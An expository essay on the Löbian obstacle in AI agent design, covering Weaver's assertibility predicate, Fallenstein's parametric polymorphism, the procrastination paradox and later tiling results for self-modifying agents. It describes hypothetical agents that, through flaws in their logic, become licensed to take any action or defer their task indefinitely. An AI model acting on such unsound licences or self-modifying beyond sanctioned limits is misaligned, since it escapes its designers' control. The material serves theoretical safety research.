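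Fallenstein's warning about levels of provability still applies, although Weaver does not discuss it. If an assistant reports A whenever it has proved A with *some* number of boxes, without giving the number, M has no particular licence to act on. Dropping the count would again make every action acceptable. If an action counted as acceptable whenever its acceptability was assertible, assertible soundness would bring back Fallenstein's argument from Löb's theorem.

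### What the agent gains

The puzzles disappear, but it is less clear how much M has learned about its own reasoning. If every sentence were assertible, assertible soundness would be true but worthless. Weaver uses this interpretation to prove consistency and does not treat it as an objection. M cannot rule it out by adding an axiom. S□ proves not-not-□(0=1), and □(0=1) implies □A for every A, so S□ proves not-not-□A for every A. Adding an axiom that some particular sentence is not assertible would therefore make S□ inconsistent.

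The best reply is that M acts on what it can prove. The trivial interpretation shows that S□ cannot rule out □(0=1), but it does not show that S□ proves it. If S is sound, the safety theorem guarantees that S□ does not prove it. This is a good defence of the box rule as an engineering choice, whatever □ describes.

The double negation creates a more practical risk, which Weaver does not connect with agents. Whatever the state of the ship, M can prove that "the ship will not blow up" is not not assertible, and it can prove the same of "the ship will blow up". If M applied excluded middle to □A even once, it could derive □A from not-not-□A, and the box rule would then permit the launch. M is therefore safe only if it never reasons classically about □.

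M has to verify more about an assistant than which axioms it uses. Most mathematical reasoning is classical, and an assistant that treated □ like any other predicate could justify anything. A proof checker can enforce the restriction on reasoning about □, so this risk is manageable.

The guarantee also comes from outside M. M cannot prove both that S is sound and that the safety theorem holds, because together these imply Con(S□). M's designers must therefore already trust S, and they need a stronger theory than M's to prove the theorem. For ZFC with an assertibility predicate, Weaver expects a version of the theorem to follow if there are inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove they exist.

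Designers who give S to a machine M presumably believe that the axioms of S are true, so they could add Con(S), or the whole soundness scheme for S, to M's axioms. M would then be able to prove more, but the new axioms would apply only to proofs in the old system. Assertible soundness covers every proof in S□, including those that use the jump axiom and capture. This is the main advantage of Weaver's approach over strengthening S. The drawback is that M obtains □A instead of A.

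Finally, the safety theorem covers only sentences of arithmetic, so it does not cover "the ship will not blow up." Weaver calls arithmetic a convenient vehicle and expects that many other formal systems could accommodate an assertibility predicate. The proof suggests that if S also had axioms about engines and fuel, false basic statements about them could enter at stage 0 along with the false equations, and the rest of the construction would be much the same. But "S is sound" would then mean that M's physical theory is true, which is much harder to trust than PA.

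### Believing in soundness without proving it

The box rule makes the step from □A to action part of M's programming rather than part of the formal system. Morgan Rogers's LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* moves the whole question of soundness outside the formal system. Rogers argues that formulas have no meaning until something maps them to features of the agent's environment. Whether proofs lead to truths depends on that mapping, and no proof in the agent's logic, L, can establish that the mapping is right. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may follow its logic perfectly and still draw false conclusions about the game. Every reasoner must therefore rely on an unproved belief that its logic is sound, and should revise that belief if experience contradicts it. An agent with this belief can accept a proof in L from any source, just as it accepts its own, and Rogers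 believes this dissolves the Löbian obstacle.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, objected in the comments that this only creates a new system, L′, which consists of L and the belief that L is sound. An agent that reasons in L′ can trust agents that use L. It cannot trust agents that share its belief in L, and so it cannot trust itself. If the belief also covered itself, so that it read "L together with this belief is sound", L′ would be inconsistent unless it were too weak for Gödel's theorems to apply. Rogers answered that the other agent need only supply proofs in L, whatever else it believes. Demski kept asking what the agent would then do differently, given that Rogers had said the belief does not change its reasoning. (Demski later regretted having insisted on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle.)

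Rogers is right that Löb's theorem does not stop an agent from acting on proofs in L without first proving L sound. When an assistant reports a proof, this amounts to the relaxed rule that Prov(A) licenses whatever A licenses. The disjunctive puzzle is harder for Rogers, because the agent must use its belief in soundness as a premise to get from "A or Prov(A)" to A, which makes the argument a proof in L′, not in L. An agent that accepts only proofs in L could not accept this argument from an assistant. M can, because S□ derives □A from the same disjunction without a stronger system. If the assistant reports that it has proved □A, M infers □□A, which also satisfies the box rule.

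## Handing over to a successor that can act

In the puzzles about trust, M has a report that one particular sentence has a proof. A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve, because M must vouch for every judgement the successor might make, before any reports arrive. Weaver notes that a machine that rewrites its own code has the same task, because it must know in advance that its later self will prove only truths.

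The box rule does not remove the difficulty. Let G be the sentence "M's goal is achieved", and suppose the successor acts only after proving that its action leads to G. M can then show that building the successor leads to □G, which is enough if M accepts □G. But a successor that reasons like M will also accept □G, and then M can show only □□G. If the successor follows the box rule in full and accepts G with any number of boxes in front of it, M cannot name a number of boxes that is sure to be enough.

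Weaver's modest answer is to forbid the successor from acting. It may prove theorems and report them, but M decides what to do. M therefore trusts each report as it would an assistant's, which the box rule already handles. For a machine that rewrites itself, the designers would restrict which parts of its code it may change. But under this approach M can never hand over its goal.

### Two constructions from the tiling-agents paper

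Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted chains of successors that act, each approving the next. A finite chain is easy to get from a sequence of theories, numbered from 0, in which each theory after the first adds the soundness scheme for the one before it. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the example of an agent that starts with theory 7. After seven rewrites it reaches theory 0, and the same argument cannot justify an eighth.

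If ZFC is consistent, Herreshoff's construction makes the descent endless by counting down from a number that does not exist, the code x of the first proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The theory Tₙ is defined as if it were x − n levels above PA. For any particular n, PA can check by computation that n does not code such a proof, so Tₙ can prove that there is still a level below it and that Tₙ₊₁ is sound.

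These theories are consistent if ZFC is. If ZFC contained a contradiction, x would exist, and the theories would belong to an ordinary hierarchy that ZFC can prove consistent. A contradiction in T₀ would therefore give a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But every Tₙ proves that x exists, and so falsely proves that ZFC is inconsistent. An agent with this belief could do damage. If asked to ensure that a ship is launched, it might build a machine that searches ZFC for a contradiction and launches the ship when it finds one.

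Benja Fallenstein's construction, parametric polymorphism, avoids false theorems. It adds to the agent's theory a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified number, and an axiom scheme of limited trust:

if κ > 0 and A(κ) is provable, then A(κ − 1)

This is true for every ordinary value of κ. When κ is 0, the scheme is vacuously true. If every theorem is true with κ = n, then the scheme is true with κ = n + 1, and so are the theorems that follow from it.

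Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that the world will stay safe for the next κ steps, and its successor uses the same theory and the same test. The parent knows the successor will have a proof of safety for κ steps, and from this it infers safety for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step it takes itself brings the total back to κ, so the parent can approve the successor, and the successor can approve another. The drawback is that every agent in the chain treats the future as having an unknown finite bound. The designers can see that the argument works for every value of κ and so for all time, but the agent's own test covers only the next κ steps.

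Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also report a failed attempt in which an agent accepts "provably provably … provably A" for some number of repetitions, so that every agent could apply the same test. Let P be the sentence "for some k, A is provable k times over". The parent knows that its successor will have proved P, and needs to conclude that P is true. But by Löb's theorem, the parent can prove Prov(P) → P only if P is already a theorem.

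### From nine boxes to κ boxes

Weaver found the two constructions clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor", and suspected that any solution would. His own chain starts from a finite case, which he described to MIRI in 2014. An agent that accepts G with nine boxes in front can build a successor that accepts at most eight. If the successor proves G with eight boxes, then by assertible soundness that sentence is assertible, which adds the ninth box. The successor can build one that accepts seven, and so on until an agent accepts no boxes and must prove G itself. Unlike the agents on the ladder of theories, these agents all reason in the same system and differ only in how many boxes they accept.

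To continue the chain for ever, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on to the base system S, with the axioms

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

The result is S\*, and adding the assertibility predicate and its axioms gives S\*□. The first agent, M₁, may take an action if it can prove in S\*□ that taking it leads to G with κ₁ boxes. The second, M₂, needs a proof that its action leads to G with κ₂ boxes, and so on. M₁ must also know that M₂ acts only with such a proof and that M₂ will do something once activated. Weaver suggests that the second fact could be trivial if a slow method of achieving G is available and M₂'s job is to look for a faster one.

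M₁ can now derive its licence to activate M₂:

1. Suppose M₁ activates M₂. Then M₂ takes some action, and there is a proof of "if M₂ takes this action, then G with κ₂ boxes".
2. By assertible soundness, that conditional is assertible.
3. M₂ does take the action, so by capture "M₂ takes this action" is assertible.
4. By the implication axiom, "G with κ₂ boxes" is assertible, which puts one more box in front of G.
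5. Since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, G now has κ₁ boxes, as M₁'s licence requires.

M₂ can activate M₃ by the same argument. Weaver's defence of capture does not fully support step 3, because it was about proofs of mathematical sentences. If M₂'s behaviour is a computation, running the computation supplies a proof of what M₂ does, but a physical action does not come with a proof.

The constants decrease without end, which no sequence of ordinary numbers can do. But a single proof in S\* uses only finitely many of the new axioms. If it mentions only κ₁ to κ₁₀₀, we can read κ₁ as 100, κ₂ as 99 and so on down to κ₁₀₀ as 1, and every axiom about the constants that the proof uses is true. The same holds for any proof of a contradiction, so S\* is consistent if S is. Only a nonstandard model can satisfy all the axioms at once. Such a model obeys the axioms of arithmetic but contains "infinite" numbers beyond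 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Weaver regards the agents' licences as effectively equivalent, although later agents accept fewer boxes and so seem to have stricter ones. His reason is that the constants have no definite values, and replacing κ with κ + 1 turns each agent into its predecessor.

Weaver acknowledges that the licences break the box rule. M₂ accepts κ₂ boxes but must refuse κ₂ + 1, because otherwise M₁ could no longer approve M₂. So the puzzle of the trusted assistant returns for M₂. If an assistant reports that M₂'s licence is provable, M₂ gains one box too many and cannot act. Weaver suggests that transfinite numbers of boxes might restore the rule, but does not work this out.

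A more serious problem concerns two theorems that Weaver assumes without proof. He takes it that versions of assertible soundness and of the safety theorem hold for S\*□. The original safety theorem required a sound base system, however, and no choice of ordinary numbers makes all the axioms about the κs true. In fact, the two assumptions conflict:

- For every number n, S\*□ proves κ₁ > n from the first n + 1 of the new axioms. S\*□ can also prove this general fact about its own proofs.
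- Within S\*□, κ₁ is itself a number. Call it m. Then "κ₁ > m" is provable, and by assertible soundness it is assertible.
- Since κ₁ = m, capture makes "κ₁ = m" assertible too.
- Together these give □(0=1), and therefore □A for every A.

M₁ would then be licensed to take any action, whether or not it served the goal. Reading κ₁ as a large ordinary number does not prevent this, because assertible soundness covers all the new axioms at once, even in a proof that uses only a few of them directly. Weaver's paper does not discuss the conflict. A repair would have to restrict capture or assertible soundness for sentences about the κs, and step 2 of the derivation applies assertible soundness to a sentence of this kind. The finite chain that starts with nine boxes does not have this problem, and neither does Fallenstein's construction, which never asserts that κ exceeds every ordinary number.

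### Putting off the task for ever

An endless chain can also fail because every agent in it puts off acting. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button at some point. At each step, it can press the button or wait until the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that its goal will be achieved either way, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

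The Procrastination Theorem, due to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, formalizes this story as a limit on chains of theories. If a computer can list a sequence of theories that each contain PA, and each theory proves the soundness scheme for the next, then the theories cannot all be sound.

In the proof, the nth agent uses the nth theory and has enough time to search for a proof that some later agent will press the button. It waits if it finds one and presses otherwise. The nth theory proves that the next agent will either press or have a proof that a later agent will. It also proves that the next theory is sound, so it proves that some later agent will press. Every agent finds this proof and waits, so every theory has proved a falsehood. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC cannot trust its later self, so it presses at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian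 obstacle as the way the paradox is solved in ZFC.

The agents in Weaver's chain can pass the task on forever, because M₁ needs to know only that M₂ will act in some way, and activating M₃ counts as acting. In the finite chain, the last agent cannot delegate and has to achieve G itself. Fallenstein's κ also prevents endless delay if the goal is to press the button within κ steps, because the agent cannot rule out that κ is 0, in which case waiting would fail.

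A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, doubted that the paradox points to a real problem, because in a finite universe the chain must end and someone will press the button. That is correct if the agents take the end into account. An agent that trusts its successors without regard to how many remain can still conclude, even at the last moment, that waiting is safe.

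The theorem still allows some goals. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein describes a construction, found with Paul Christiano, that modifies Herreshoff's. Each theory proves only that the next is consistent, and all of them are sound if ZFC is consistent. This is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world" if a finite computation can check whether the world has survived up to any given time. If the world were destroyed, the successor's theory could prove it by that computation. If the successor had also proved that the world would survive, its theory would be inconsistent, but the parent's theory proves that it is consistent. The button goal doesn't meet the condition, because no finite amount of waiting proves that nobody will ever press the button.

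Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that give less weight to the distant future, since for such agents most of what matters happens within a finite time. The LessWrong commenter jessicata also expected this discounting to help, but was unsure whether we should want it, because it makes a civilisation that lasts a very long time and then dies almost as good as one that lasts for ever.

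In February 2014 Weaver told MIRI that the Procrastination Theorem made his suspicion about nonstandard solutions precise. He said it was not clear that an agent should be allowed to build a duplicate of itself and delegate its goals to it, since the duplicate might do the same. He felt "something essential is missing from our current problem description" and recommended looking for ways to change that description. Of the existing approaches, he preferred Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism to his own. The conflict between the κ axioms and capture is another reason to prefer it.

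### Tiling after 2014

Logicians still study descending chains of theories for their own sake. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) examines when each theory in a sequence can prove that the next has a given degree of consistency, and finds that the answer depends partly on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic.

Research on agents moved towards probability, but replacing proof with probability does not by itself guarantee that the task gets done. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

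In March 2025 Demski and colleagues proved tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to do so. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

One version of UDT chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. If only outward behaviour affects utility, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying. The agent has already worked out all its future actions and does not need to trust anyone, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a parent to approve a successor whose choices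 it cannot predict.

Another version of UDT chooses one action at a time, so it may not know its later choices in advance. The corresponding theorem needs five assumptions. One is that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. Another is that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best choice it could now name, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. This second assumption serves much of the purpose that the soundness scheme would serve for M, since it lets the agent rely on reasoning it has not yet carried out. The theorem then shows that the agent has no strict preference for changing itself, which is a weaker result than showing that it would approve a more capable successor.

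*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, replaces this assumption with learning. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by some amount, its preference for modifying itself can grow by at most that amount. As the agent learns, the average error over all rounds shrinks towards zero. One version requires the agent to try every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent can test a self-modification by imitating its effects, without making an irreversible change. But a low average error over many rounds gives little assurance about a decision made only once, and the follow-up says that a one-step agent cannot use this approach. It also leaves open the case of a successor that learns separately, with its own estimates.

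Two papers from 2026 respond to the obstacle by limiting what an agent must verify, though neither cites Weaver or uses an assertibility predicate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats full certification of a successor as impossible and accepts approximate trust over a bounded period instead. *The Self-Improvement Problem* concerns the limits of what any program can verify about proposed changes to itself, and recommends restricting the system to finite sets of proposals and bounded tests.
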